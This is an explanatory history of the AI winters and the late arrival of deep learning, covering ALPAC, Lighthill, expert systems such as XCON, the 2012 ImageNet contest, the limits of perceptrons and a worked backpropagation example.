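# The AI Winters and the Delay Before Deep Learning: What Signs Came Before the Progress of the Early 2010s

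## What is an AI winter, and what happened in 2012?

An AI winter is a period in which funding for artificial intelligence (AI) and interest in it fall sharply after disappointed expectations. Most accounts count two. The last one ended in the early 2010s, when computer scientists found that neural networks, a type of program many of them had given up on, could recognise objects in photographs far better than anything else they had. The main method for training these networks had been widely known since 1986. This raises the questions of why the result took about another quarter of a century, and whether anyone watching the field before 2012 could have told that it was about to advance.

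*How the AI Boom Went Bust*, an article by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, traces the term "AI winter" to 1984, the height of an AI boom. That year, the Yale professor Drew McDermott introduced a conference panel on "The Dark Ages of AI" and described a worst case in which the big government programmes collapsed, start-ups failed, nobody could get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. McDermott thought this unlikely, but by the end of the decade it was happening more or less as he had described.

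### Two ways to build an intelligent program

For most of its history, the field relied on symbolic AI, in which a program manipulates symbols using explicit rules that people write by hand. The best-known commercial form was the expert system, a program that applies rules collected from human specialists to a narrow task. Mycin, an expert system from Stanford, diagnosed blood infections. To build an expert system, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialists, wrote down candidate rules and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules that had led to it and asked the specialists what should change.

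Instead of such rules, a neural network has many simple units, called neurons, with connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how much one unit's output counts in the next unit's calculation. If a unit receives 0.9 and 0.2 from two neighbours, over connections with weights of 2 and −1, it calculates 0.9 × 2 + 0.2 × −1 = 1.6 and passes on a number that depends on that sum. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the layer before. *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, gives the example of a network that reads handwritten digits. The network takes the brightness of every pixel as input, and its last layer gives a probability for each digit from 0 to 9.

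Training means using examples to find good weights. The weights start out random. When the network is shown an image of a 2, for example, the training procedure strengthens the connections that push the output towards "2" and weakens those that push it towards other digits. Each adjustment is small, and the procedure repeats over thousands or millions of images. Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised in 1986, computes how much each weight contributed to the error, working backwards from the output layer. Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers.

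### From 1956 to 2012

AI took its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Scientists began experimenting with single-layer neural networks in the late 1950s, but the founders of the leading laboratories, at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, preferred the symbolic approach, and by the 1970s neural networks had fallen out of favour. Many accounts place a first AI winter between 1974 and 1980. Haigh disputes this in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM. He argues that the AI research community kept growing through those years, and that any cut in funding fell mainly on a few prominent laboratories.

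The later winter is not in dispute. Expert systems boomed in the 1980s and collapsed at the end of the decade, and by Haigh's count the slump that followed lasted two decades. Enthusiasm for neural networks returned with backpropagation in 1986, and by the mid-1990s banks were using them to read cheques, but then interest faded again. Much of the work continued under other names, such as machine learning and pattern recognition. By 2008 many researchers had moved to support vector machines, a mathematically more elegant way of sorting examples into classes. In 2009 the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's group published ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, and in 2012 a neural network won the contest the group had built on it.

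### The ImageNet contest of 2012

A benchmark is a fixed task and dataset on which researchers compare their systems. Computer vision is the field that tries to get computers to interpret images, and one of its early benchmarks was Caltech 101, a set of 9,000 pictures in 101 categories that Li put together during her doctorate. The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, which began in 2010, was far larger. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) is the organisers' account of it. In 2012 each team had 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 categories, including the red fox, the stingray, the water bottle and 120 breeds of dog. The teams trained their programs on these images, ran them on 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers kept secret, and sent the answers to a server for scoring.

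Every photograph carried one correct label, and this created a difficulty. A picture with the label "strawberry" may also show an apple, and a program that answers "apple" is not really wrong. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses per image. The top-5 error is the share of images whose correct label is not among the five. For N test images,

top-5 error = (1/N) × Σᵢ minⱼ dᵢⱼ

where dᵢⱼ is 0 if guess j for image i matches the label and 1 if it does not. Five random guesses out of 1,000 categories would give an error of 99.5%, and one entrant in 2014 managed exactly that. The organisers also tried two other measures, one that allowed a single guess and one that punished a confusion between two breeds of dog less than a confusion between a dog and a ship. All three put the teams in the same order.

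The contest's winning error rate fell only slightly, from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011. Both winners used features that researchers had designed by hand, such as measurements of edges and texture, and fed them to support vector machines. Li began to wonder whether the project had been a mistake. Few people in computer vision expected neural networks to help, since most assumed that a vision system had to be carefully designed by someone who understood the task. At about this time, a leading conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, who had built the cheque-reading networks, on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

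Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the 2012 contest. Their program, now known as AlexNet, was a convolutional neural network, a type whose early layers apply the same small sets of weights at every position in the image. It had eight layers and 60 million adjustable numbers, nearly all weights. Its top-5 error was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, a University of Tokyo team that used hand-designed features.

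Those commonly quoted figures make a slightly uneven comparison. The winners' paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reports that the 15.3% error rate came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first been trained on all of ImageNet rather than only the contest's images. Averaging five networks trained only on the contest's images gave 16.4%, and a single network gave 18.2%. A fair margin over the runner-up is therefore closer to ten percentage points than eleven, and a single network would still have won by eight. Chance does not explain the gap between the 16.4% entry and the runner-up, since Russakovsky and colleagues put their 99.9% confidence intervals at 16.0 to 16.8% and 25.7 to 26.7%, respectively.

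The other five teams had error rates between 26.2% and 34.5%, so the best hand-designed system of 2012 did no better than the 2011 winner. The two years are not strictly comparable, because the organisers had replaced 90 categories with dog breeds between the contests. But the choice of categories does not explain the Toronto team's improvement, because its network also did better on the images from the 2010 contest. Its error rate there was 17.0%, compared with 28.2% for the 2010 winner and 25.7% for the best result published since then.

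Krizhevsky presented the result to a packed room at a conference in Florence in October 2012. Li had planned to stay at home with her baby but flew in from California when she saw the scores. She later wrote that most of her colleagues had thought of the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass". LeCun stood up after the talk and called the result a turning point in the history of computer vision.

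Other teams moved quickly. The table lists each year's classification winner among entries that used only the contest's own training images. It also gives the number of teams that took part across all of the contest's tasks.

| Year | Teams | Winner | Method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | NEC Labs and partners | Hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 4 | Xerox Research Centre Europe and a partner | Hand-designed features | 25.8% |
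| 2012 | 6 | University of Toronto | Convolutional network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | 24 | Clarifai | Convolutional networks | 11.7% |
| 2014 | 36 | Google | Convolutional network | 6.7% |

Russakovsky and colleagues report that the "vast majority" of entries in 2013 used deep convolutional networks, and that almost all teams did in 2014. Some of this change came from new teams, since at least 18 of the 24 teams in 2013 had not competed the year before. But some existing teams also switched methods. The University of Oxford's group came third in 2012 with hand-designed features and an error of 27.0%. In 2014 it came second, with an error of 7.3%, using convolutional networks of up to 19 layers.

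The change took a little longer in object detection, a harder task that requires a program to find and outline every object in a picture. The winning system of 2013 still used hand-designed colour features and applied a convolutional network only to rescore its results. By 2014 all the leading entrants relied heavily on networks. This fits the Toronto team's own estimate that the field switched "over the next year or two". In 2015 the winning classification error fell to 3.57%, below a trained person's error of roughly 5% on the same task, and after 2017 the organisers retired the classification contest, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

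### Leading indicators and false alarms

A barometer measures air pressure, which usually drops some hours before rain. The drop is a leading indicator, a measurable sign that changes before the development it is used to predict. Puddles are a lagging indicator, because they appear only after the rain has begun. The time between the drop and the first rain is the lead time. If the pressure drops and no rain comes, the drop is a false alarm.

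On these definitions, the rush to neural networks in 2013 and 2014 was a lagging indicator. It was strong evidence that something had happened, but it could not have helped anyone predict the change in 2011. Whether a sign leads or lags depends on the development being forecast. If that development is neural networks becoming good at recognising objects, AlexNet's victory was the event itself. If it is the adoption of neural networks by the rest of computer vision, the victory was a leading indicator with a lead time of about a year. A forecaster therefore has to specify the development before looking for signs of it.

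A useful indicator must change before a breakthrough, be observable at the time, and not change when no breakthrough follows. The contest's winning error rate fails the first requirement because it fell steeply only when the breakthrough had already arrived. Between 2010 and 2011, it fell by just 2.4 percentage points, as one would expect from ordinary progress.

A sign counts only if it was observable at the time, meaning that an observer in 2010 could have obtained the information and had some reason to single it out without knowing which methods would succeed. Anyone who knows that neural networks succeeded can now pick out the papers that pointed towards them, but in 2010 those papers were mixed in with hundreds of others, many of which pointed towards methods that failed.

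False alarms are the hardest to check because they cannot be found in the history of deep learning, where progress did follow. Testing for them means looking at booms that failed. In his Communications of the ACM column on the bust, Haigh plots how often books and other texts mention artificial intelligence. Mentions surged in the 1980s, shortly before the winter, but were still falling in 2010, two years before AlexNet.

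## How deep were the winters, and what caused them?

The cuts that people later called winters followed forecasts with specific deadlines. In 1960 Herbert Simon, a founder of the AI laboratory at Carnegie Mellon, wrote that machines would be able to take over "any and all human functions in organizations" in "much less than 25 years". He expected them to match the brain at solving problems within ten years. Neither forecast had come true by 1985. Haigh, who quotes both in his Communications of the ACM column on the 1970s, adds that people working on graphics and databases were also too optimistic at the time, but their forecasts eventually came true.

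Missed deadlines were dangerous for AI because it had few other sponsors to turn to if one lost patience. In the 1960s the main sponsor was ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department (later renamed DARPA). It reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, and most of the money went to MIT and Stanford without formal competition or any commitment to deliver something specific. According to Haigh, AI depended on ARPA because a handful of laboratories did most of the work, they needed large and expensive computers, and they had produced little that a business would want to buy.

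### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

Machine translation lost its funding first. In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that turned selected Russian sentences into readable English, such as "TNT is produced from coal." The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation then funded translation research for about a decade. In October 1963 they asked for independent advice, and in April 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Labs.

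ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) defines machine translation as turning a foreign text into useful English without a human translator or editor. By that definition, nobody had ever machine-translated general scientific text, and the committee saw no immediate prospect of it. When the Georgetown project tried to produce useful translations in 1962, after eight years of work, it needed human editors to correct them. The corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translation.

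ALPAC also cited a test by the American Institutes for Research of how well people could read different English translations of Russian documents. In physics, readers of the raw machine output were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Editing the machine output reduced these gaps to 3%, 11% and 13%.

The committee printed samples from four recent systems' translations of the same article on space biology. One turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets". The committee then printed sentences from the 1954 demonstration, which were easier to read than anything the newer systems had produced. The 1954 program had only had to translate sentences its makers had picked for it, and ALPAC called such early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, objects that the comparison was unfair, because the newer systems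 were translating text nobody had prepared for them and two of the four were still prototypes. His objection is fair, but it also confirms how little the 1954 demonstration had proved.

Better machine translations might not have saved the programme, because human translators were already short of work. About 500 were looking for jobs through the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator.

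ALPAC put the government's spending on machine translation and related subjects at about $20 million over ten years. Hutchins found that the committee's own list included conferences, foreign projects and probably a good deal of computer equipment, so American research on machine translation may have received only $12–13 million. He says the report ended substantial US funding for some twenty years, although the decline had already begun. The projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, and Georgetown received no funding after 1963, but the University of Texas continued until 1975. Nelson (1967), writing in Science a few months after the report, counted only a small number of American institutions that still had projects.

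Pierce wanted the government to keep funding research on language. In a statement printed at the front of the report, he recommended that the National Science Foundation spend $2.5 to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with the help of computers. That was more than the government had spent on machine translation in an average year, even by ALPAC's higher figure. The Academy added the statement because it feared that the report alone would end support for this research too.

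### Lighthill and the limits on ARPA

In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to review AI, and published his report in 1973. According to Haigh's Communications of the ACM column, the council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in the country. Lighthill divided the field into practical automation, computer models of the brain, and work, including research on robots, that tried to join the two in a general science of machine intelligence. He supported the first two and opposed funding the third.

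His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. Many AI programs searched for a solution by trying sequences of actions. If there are ten possible actions at each step, there are 100,000 sequences of five steps and 10 billion sequences of ten. A method that works on a small puzzle can therefore become useless on a real problem, and a computer ten times faster can search only one step further in the same time.

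Researchers at MIT coped with this by limiting their programs to very small worlds. The best-known result was SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's 1971 thesis program, which took typed commands in English, moved simulated blocks around a simulated table, and answered questions about what it had done. Textbooks reprinted its conversation with Winograd for decades. Haigh recounts in his Communications of the ACM column on the bust that Winograd later admitted he had carefully scripted the conversation, and that the program was never reliable even with blocks. People had mistaken success on a tiny problem for a first step towards solving the large one, as they had with the translation demonstration of 1954.

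American funding tightened for a different reason. During the Vietnam War, members of Congress worried that the military had too much power over university research. In 1973, by Haigh's dating, Congress passed a law that barred ARPA from funding research with no direct relation to military needs. The law applied to every science ARPA supported and was not a judgment on AI, but it hurt AI research, which depended on ARPA and had few military products to show.

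One AI programme did lose funding because of its results. Between 1970 and 1975 ARPA paid several centres to build systems that could understand continuous speech. Most people thought the project had failed, and funding for speech research fell sharply in the later 1970s. In *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), the DARPA official Ron Ohlander said that the agency had sacrificed speech research for newer things it wanted to do, and that most of its AI programme had stayed intact. He had not been there at the time and was relying on what colleagues had told him, so his account is only modest evidence against a general collapse.

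### Did AI shrink in the 1970s?

In the standard account, Lighthill's report ended most British support for AI and led funders elsewhere to ask harder questions, and the field went through its first winter from about 1974 to 1980. Haigh thinks it is unclear whether an attack on one British laboratory had any such effect abroad, and in his Communications of the ACM column he checks the account against two sets of numbers.

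SIGART was the special interest group for AI within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists. It had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. By then, one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART. Its membership grew by about 23% a year during these supposedly darkest years of the winter, compared with about 19% a year before Lighthill's report. General growth in computing does not explain this, since the whole ACM grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978.

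The other set comes from Google's Ngram Viewer, which measures how often a phrase appears in a large collection of printed texts. The phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common from 1970 to 1980. The only pause in its growth came in the mid-1960s, a period most histories describe as a golden age.

These numbers are good evidence that interest in AI kept growing, but much weaker evidence about funding. Anyone could join SIGART for the price of a membership, while the laboratories at MIT and Stanford needed large government contracts. If ARPA had halved its support for both laboratories, a few hundred people would have been affected, and SIGART might still have grown. Some of the growth also came from outside AI. SIGART's bulletin included people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them as one part of American AI research. Word counts are also limited as evidence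 because a book attacking AI raises the count as much as a book praising it, and several such attacks appeared in this period.

Haigh concedes that any slowdown at DARPA would have hit the elite laboratories hardest, and that researchers from those laboratories later gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. That would explain why most histories treat a few laboratories' bad decade as the whole field's.

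If a winter requires both funding and interest to fall, the 1970s were not one, because interest rose. If a fall in funding is enough, there is a reasonable case that Britain had a winter, and that speech recognition in the United States did too. It is still unclear whether the big American laboratories had less money overall. Adding up ARPA's AI grants year by year would answer that, but Haigh's column does not attempt it.

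### The expert-system boom

By the late 1970s many researchers had given up on general-purpose reasoning and concluded that a program needs a lot of knowledge about its subject. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford turned this idea into a commercial proposition, claiming that an expert system needed only a few hundred well-chosen rules to make decisions as well as a skilled professional.

The standard example was XCON, which John McDermott (not Drew McDermott) of Carnegie Mellon built for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Customers ordering a VAX computer from DEC could choose from many components. Some orders left out essential parts, and others combined parts that would not work together. Technical editors had to check each order by hand, which delayed deliveries. DEC had tried several times to automate the job and failed. XCON used rules to check the order, add missing parts and work out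 where each part should go in the cabinet.

XCON worked, and DEC boasted that it and a related system saved the company more than $40 million a year. Middlesex University's lecture notes, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, give a lower figure of $25 million and report that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy. Both savings figures may be off by $10 million or more, since DEC was also advertising its own skill in AI.

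XCON was hard to keep up to date. Haigh counts 480 rules in the first release, while *R1 And Beyond*, an account by the DEC employee Polit, gives about 750 for the version delivered in 1980. DEC gave the system to a group of its own engineers, most of whom knew little about AI. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain it themselves, and by then it had about 1,000 rules. DEC later set up a training programme for such staff, with a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

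XCON kept growing because DEC kept changing its products. By 1987 it had 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year, according to *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987). It still performed well, but it was becoming harder to change, and DEC was developing a new rule language to rewrite the system. In 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems.

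This was probably still a good deal for DEC, since 59 people would have cost less than $12 million a year even at $200,000 each. But few companies had a problem worth tens of millions of dollars or could hire that many specialists. Firms that had bought software to replace scarce experts had to compete for these specialists, who were also scarce and whose wages the boom had driven up.

### Governments join in

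Public money made the boom much bigger. In the early 1980s Japan launched its Fifth Generation project, a national effort to build new kinds of computers, including ones that people could use in ordinary language. Feigenbaum campaigned to persuade Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles, unless the government invested heavily in expert systems. Britain responded to Japan's project with the Alvey programme, and Europe with ESPRIT.

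In 1983 DARPA started the Strategic Computing Initiative. Its managers promised Congress direct military applications and chose self-driving vehicles as one of the tests. In a Communications of the ACM column on the bust, Haigh notes that the plan depended on the assumption that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision were ready for large-scale use and mainly needed better hardware.

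An American industrial consortium backed an even more ambitious project, Doug Lenat's Cyc, a program meant to have the everyday knowledge that people take for granted. Lenat estimated that typing in an encyclopedia's worth of this knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years, after which Cyc could learn the rest by reading. The consortium gave him 400 researchers and more than $500 million. Cyc eventually reached 30 million rules, but it never became able to read general text as Lenat had intended.

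### What could the 1984 panel see?

Drew McDermott described his "AI Winter" a year after Strategic Computing began. The transcript he and his colleagues published shows that he had little hard evidence for it. He spoke of unease among researchers who had been in AI for more than about four years and worried that expectations were too high.

Roger Schank, also of Yale, gave a more specific warning. Large companies such as Xerox, Texas Instruments and Exxon were setting up AI groups, but there were not enough trained people to fill them, and many of the new staff had simply read a book about AI. Schank expected these groups to disappoint. The companies' presidents would then complain to senior people at the Defense Department, and research money would dry up. He also reported that someone at ARPA had told him the agency had more money for research than there were researchers to spend it on.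 Meanwhile, good scientists were leaving the universities to develop products. (Schank had founded a company himself, as he admitted.)

Someone in the audience asked the panel to name expert systems from the previous five years, other than XCON, that were successfully in use. John McDermott listed several, but he did not know how much money they saved or how regularly anyone used them. Another audience member, from a very large company, said that his small AI group was already trying to drop the term "AI". This was at the height of the boom, whereas in Drew McDermott's worst case everybody renamed their projects after the crash.

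The panelists disagreed about whether this would end badly. John McDermott argued that customers with inflated hopes would learn what the technology could do and carry on, as long as some systems were useful. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University expected a mild "AI dusk". Ohlander correctly predicted a shakeout among the companies selling AI machines and expert systems. But he also expected government funding to hold up or even increase, and put the chance of another cut like the one to speech research at "nil".

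An observer in 1984 could therefore have noticed that trained staff were scarce, that scientists were moving into sales and product work, and that very few systems had proven savings. The last sign is the most telling, since anyone could have checked it by asking customers. Measures of popularity would have misled the observer, because printed mentions of AI were surging and attendance at AI conferences kept rising for two more years. Schank's reasoning was sound, but he could not say when the money would run out.

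### The collapse of the late 1980s

DARPA abandoned its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987. Speech recognition had made good progress under the agency's Strategic Computing program, but other projects had disappointed, and the Reagan administration was cutting budgets. The agency's leaders quietly moved the computing money to high-performance machines for numerical work. Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without producing a computer that sold well.

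Companies that sold Lisp machines were in trouble by then too. Lisp was AI researchers' favourite programming language, and two MIT spin-offs sold expensive workstations with processors designed to run it quickly. In the late 1980s, much cheaper ordinary workstations became fast enough to run Lisp, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed. This would have hurt their makers even if expert systems had thrived.

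Hype does not fully explain the expert-system crash, because other hyped products survived. In his Communications of the ACM column, Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas that many people doubted, went through impressive prototypes, and reached the market through start-ups with university connections. Oracle, one of the database start-ups, became one of the world's most successful companies. The market for expert systems failed, in Haigh's view, because most customers could not build up the skills to use them well. DEC had the same problem with XCON, but these customers had less to gain from expert systems than DEC did.

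Haigh's *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, traces the slump. Investors stopped funding AI start-ups, and research grants became harder to get, which left fewer openings for graduate students and young researchers. Combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply after peaking in 1986 and reached its lowest point around 1999. Between 1995 and 2010, no one won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for work on AI. By 2010, printed texts mentioned AI less than a third as often as at the peak.

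Universities were less affected. Haigh found no sign that AI courses disappeared or that established professors left the field in large numbers. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s. The winter was deepest in the expert-system industry and in American and British funding.

The measures of interest also diverged. Conference attendance had fully recovered by the early 2010s, when mentions of AI in print were near their lowest. Much of the recovery was at specialised meetings in fields such as robotics, computer vision and neural networks, where people often avoided the name AI. Anyone relying on the word counts in 2010 would have concluded that the field was still shrinking.

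### Speech recognition under another name

Some of the best progress of the slump came from researchers who ignored the main lesson of expert systems and used statistical methods. In the 1970s most researchers believed that a computer needed a great deal of knowledge to handle language. Victor Yngve, who ran MIT's translation project, had written in 1964 that good machine translation would have to wait until the machine could "understand" the text. A group at IBM under Fred Jelinek tried statistics instead.

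Their program used a hidden Markov model, which treats the spoken words as hidden causes of the sounds that the computer records. For a recording A, the standard method is to look for the sequence of words W that gives the highest value of

P(W) × P(A | W)

The first factor is the probability of that sequence in ordinary English, which the program estimates by counting how often one word follows another in a large body of text. The second is the probability of hearing those sounds if someone spoke those words. "Flour" and "flower" sound the same, so the second factor is the same for both. But if "flour" follows "wheat" far more often than "flower" does in the training text, the first factor is higher for "flour", and the program chooses it without using any information about what flour is.

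It did need a lot of text, which was hard to find before the web. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, IBM's best source was a collection of legal documents, about 100 million words, that it had transcribed while defending itself against an antitrust case. It also needed a lot of computing. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence, which was too slow for a commercial product. Cheaper processors and memory, rather than a new theory of language, turned the same basic approach into dictation software for home computers by the end of the 1990s.

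IBM applied similar statistics to translation in the late 1980s, again with striking results. By about 1992, statistical methods had replaced hand-written rules in mainstream language processing. ARPA had called its speech programme artificial intelligence, but IBM did not use the term for Jelinek's work.

Others avoided the AI label too. Companies renamed rule-based software "business logic". Neural network researchers met at their own conference, Neural Information Processing Systems, which began in 1987 and by the 2010s was much larger than the American AI association's annual meeting. In 2011 Michael Wooldridge, who was chairing the main European AI conference, invited machine learning researchers to join its programme committee, but few were interested.

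## Why did neural networks take so long to train well?

The first neural networks to attract much attention were perceptrons, which Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell developed in the late 1950s with military money. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes Rosenblatt's Mark I machine, which had a 20-by-20 grid of light sensors, 512 intermediate units with fixed connections to up to 40 sensors each, and eight output units. Researchers call it a single-layer perceptron because training adjusted only the weights between the intermediate units and the outputs.

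Rosenblatt showed that his training procedure would find suitable weights for a task in a finite number of steps if such weights existed, but for some very simple tasks they don't exist.

### What a single layer cannot compute

The standard example is exclusive-or. Two inputs are each 0 or 1, and the output should be 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose the inputs x₁ and x₂ connect directly to an output unit, which gives 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. The four possible inputs then impose four requirements:

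- 0 and 0 must give 0, so θ ≥ 0.
- 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ > θ.
- 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ > θ.
- 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

But if w₁ and w₂ are both greater than θ, their sum is greater than 2θ, which is at least θ because θ is not negative. That contradicts the last requirement, so no weights work, however long the training lasts.

One extra unit solves the problem. It switches on only when both inputs are 1, and its connection to the output has a weight of −2. The two inputs also connect directly to the output, with weights of 1, and the output's threshold is 0.5.

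| x₁ | x₂ | Extra unit | Sum at the output | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

The Mark I had intermediate units between its inputs and output, now called hidden units. If one of them happened to respond to the right pair of sensors, the machine could compute exclusive-or for that pair. This made it harder to find the real limits of such a machine, and Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT spent several years on the problem before publishing *Perceptrons* in 1969.

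In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert assumed that each intermediate unit could see only a small part of the picture. Without that restriction, a single unit could look at the whole picture and compute the answer alone, so the network would no longer be combining many simple local observations. They then proved that some tasks are impossible under the restriction. One is parity, which extends exclusive-or to a whole picture: the network must decide whether the number of dark points is odd or even. This requires at least one intermediate unit that sees every point.

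Another such task is deciding whether a figure is all in one piece. In one example, three long horizontal bars lie one above another. At the left end, a short vertical line joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom bar, and another line does the same at the right end. If both lines go to the same outer bar, the other outer bar is left unattached. The figure is in one piece only if the lines go to different outer bars, so the task is exclusive-or again. Since no intermediate unit receives input from both ends, the output unit has to add up evidence from the left and the right, and the four requirements above show that adding cannot work.

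An ordinary computer program can do both tasks easily. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied that people also cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. His reply is fair if the aim is to imitate human perception, but it doesn't much help someone who wants a useful machine.

The book proved nothing about networks with several layers of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement" that extending the perceptron in this way would be "sterile", and called for research to confirm or reject it. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, admits that some hostility lay behind the work, because he thought neural network research was wasting money and effort. But he says more than half of the book is about what perceptrons can do, and that readers wrongly took it as proof that all neural networks were bad.

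### Did the book stop the research?

In the popular history, *Perceptrons* halted neural network research for over a decade. Olazaran (1996) argues in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* that this reading became official only because symbolic AI was establishing itself as the legitimate approach and controlled the field's resources. The book's proofs were open to several interpretations.

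Two of the three main American groups working on neural networks had left the subject before *Perceptrons* appeared in 1969, according to Olazaran's earlier thesis. Bernard Widrow, an engineer, had taken his learning methods into antennas and telephone systems, where they worked well. The group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money for neural networks in 1966 and moved to robots. Only Rosenblatt, at Cornell, continued. The Office of Naval Research gave out grants of $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could spend millions, but he never got ARPA's money. A Cornell colleague blamed the law that tied military research to military needs. Olazaran links that law to the 1970 defence budget, three years before the date Haigh gives. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

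However, Minsky had been making many of the book's arguments since the late 1950s, and the neural network researchers Olazaran interviewed confirmed that those arguments had already done damage by the mid-1960s, before the book was published.

Olazaran also says that nothing in the critics' case made it intrinsically superior to the other side's. This goes too far, because his own evidence shows a serious technical problem. Rosenblatt knew that hidden layers would help, but in 1962 he wrote that his perceptrons still lacked, among other things, an efficient way to train the earlier connections. Widrow's group and the Stanford group also looked for a method without finding one. Better funding might have kept people searching, but in 1969 nobody in the field could show a multilayer network that learned well.

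### How backpropagation works

When a network with hidden units gives a wrong answer, it is hard to tell which weights caused the error, because the training examples specify the correct output but not what any hidden unit should do.

One way to train a network is to change each weight slightly in turn, run the network again and see whether the error falls. For a network with a million weights, that takes a million and one runs to work out a single adjustment. Backpropagation gets the same information from one forward run and one backward pass. *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (Griewank, 2012) quotes a 1982 estimate that computing a quantity together with its sensitivity to every input usually takes only about 1.5 times as much work as computing the quantity alone, however many inputs there are. However, it needs more memory, because the computer has to keep the intermediate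 results for the backward pass.

The method needs units that respond smoothly. A perceptron's output jumps from 0 to 1, so a slight change in a weight usually changes nothing. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any total input z into an output between 0 and 1:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If a unit's output is y, the slope of this curve is y(1 − y).

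The smallest possible two-layer network has one input x, one hidden unit h and one output y. Let x = 1, the weight from x to h be w₁ = 0.4, and the weight from h to y be w₂ = 0.5. The correct answer is d = 1, and the error is E = ½(y − d)².

The forward pass gives h = σ(0.4 × 1) = 0.599 and y = σ(0.5 × 0.599) = 0.574. The output is too low by 0.426. The backward pass then has four steps:

1. Multiply the output's error by the output unit's slope: (0.574 − 1) × 0.574 × 0.426 = −0.104. This is the output unit's error signal, and it measures how much the error would change if the unit's total input rose.
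2. Multiply that signal by h to get the effect of w₂: −0.104 × 0.599 = −0.062.
3. Send the signal back through w₂ and multiply it by the hidden unit's slope: −0.104 × 0.5 × 0.599 × 0.401 = −0.0125. This is the hidden unit's error signal.
4. Multiply it by x to get the effect of w₁: −0.0125 × 1 = −0.0125.

Both results are negative, so raising either weight reduces the error. Raising each weight by the size of its result brings w₁ to 0.4125 and w₂ to 0.562, which increases the output from 0.574 to 0.584. Training repeats this many times. When a hidden unit feeds several others, step 3 adds up the signals returning from all of them. With more layers, the same step repeats once for each layer.

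Rumelhart and colleagues tried the method on small problems. A network with six inputs and two hidden units learned to tell whether a row of six zeros and ones was symmetrical, after 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows. Another network learned the relationships in two families, one English and one Italian, with identical family trees. Given a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "aunt", it had to name the relative. The researchers trained it on 100 of the 104 facts, and it got the other four right. Its inputs did not include generation or nationality, but one hidden unit came to represent a person's generation and another whether the person was English or Italian. Four test questions are very few, but the hidden units showed that a network could learn useful features that nobody had specified, which the perceptron could not do.

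The researchers also addressed the worry that small downhill steps might leave a network stuck in a local minimum, where every small change makes the error worse even though much better weights exist elsewhere. They said this happened very rarely, and only in networks with barely enough connections for the task.

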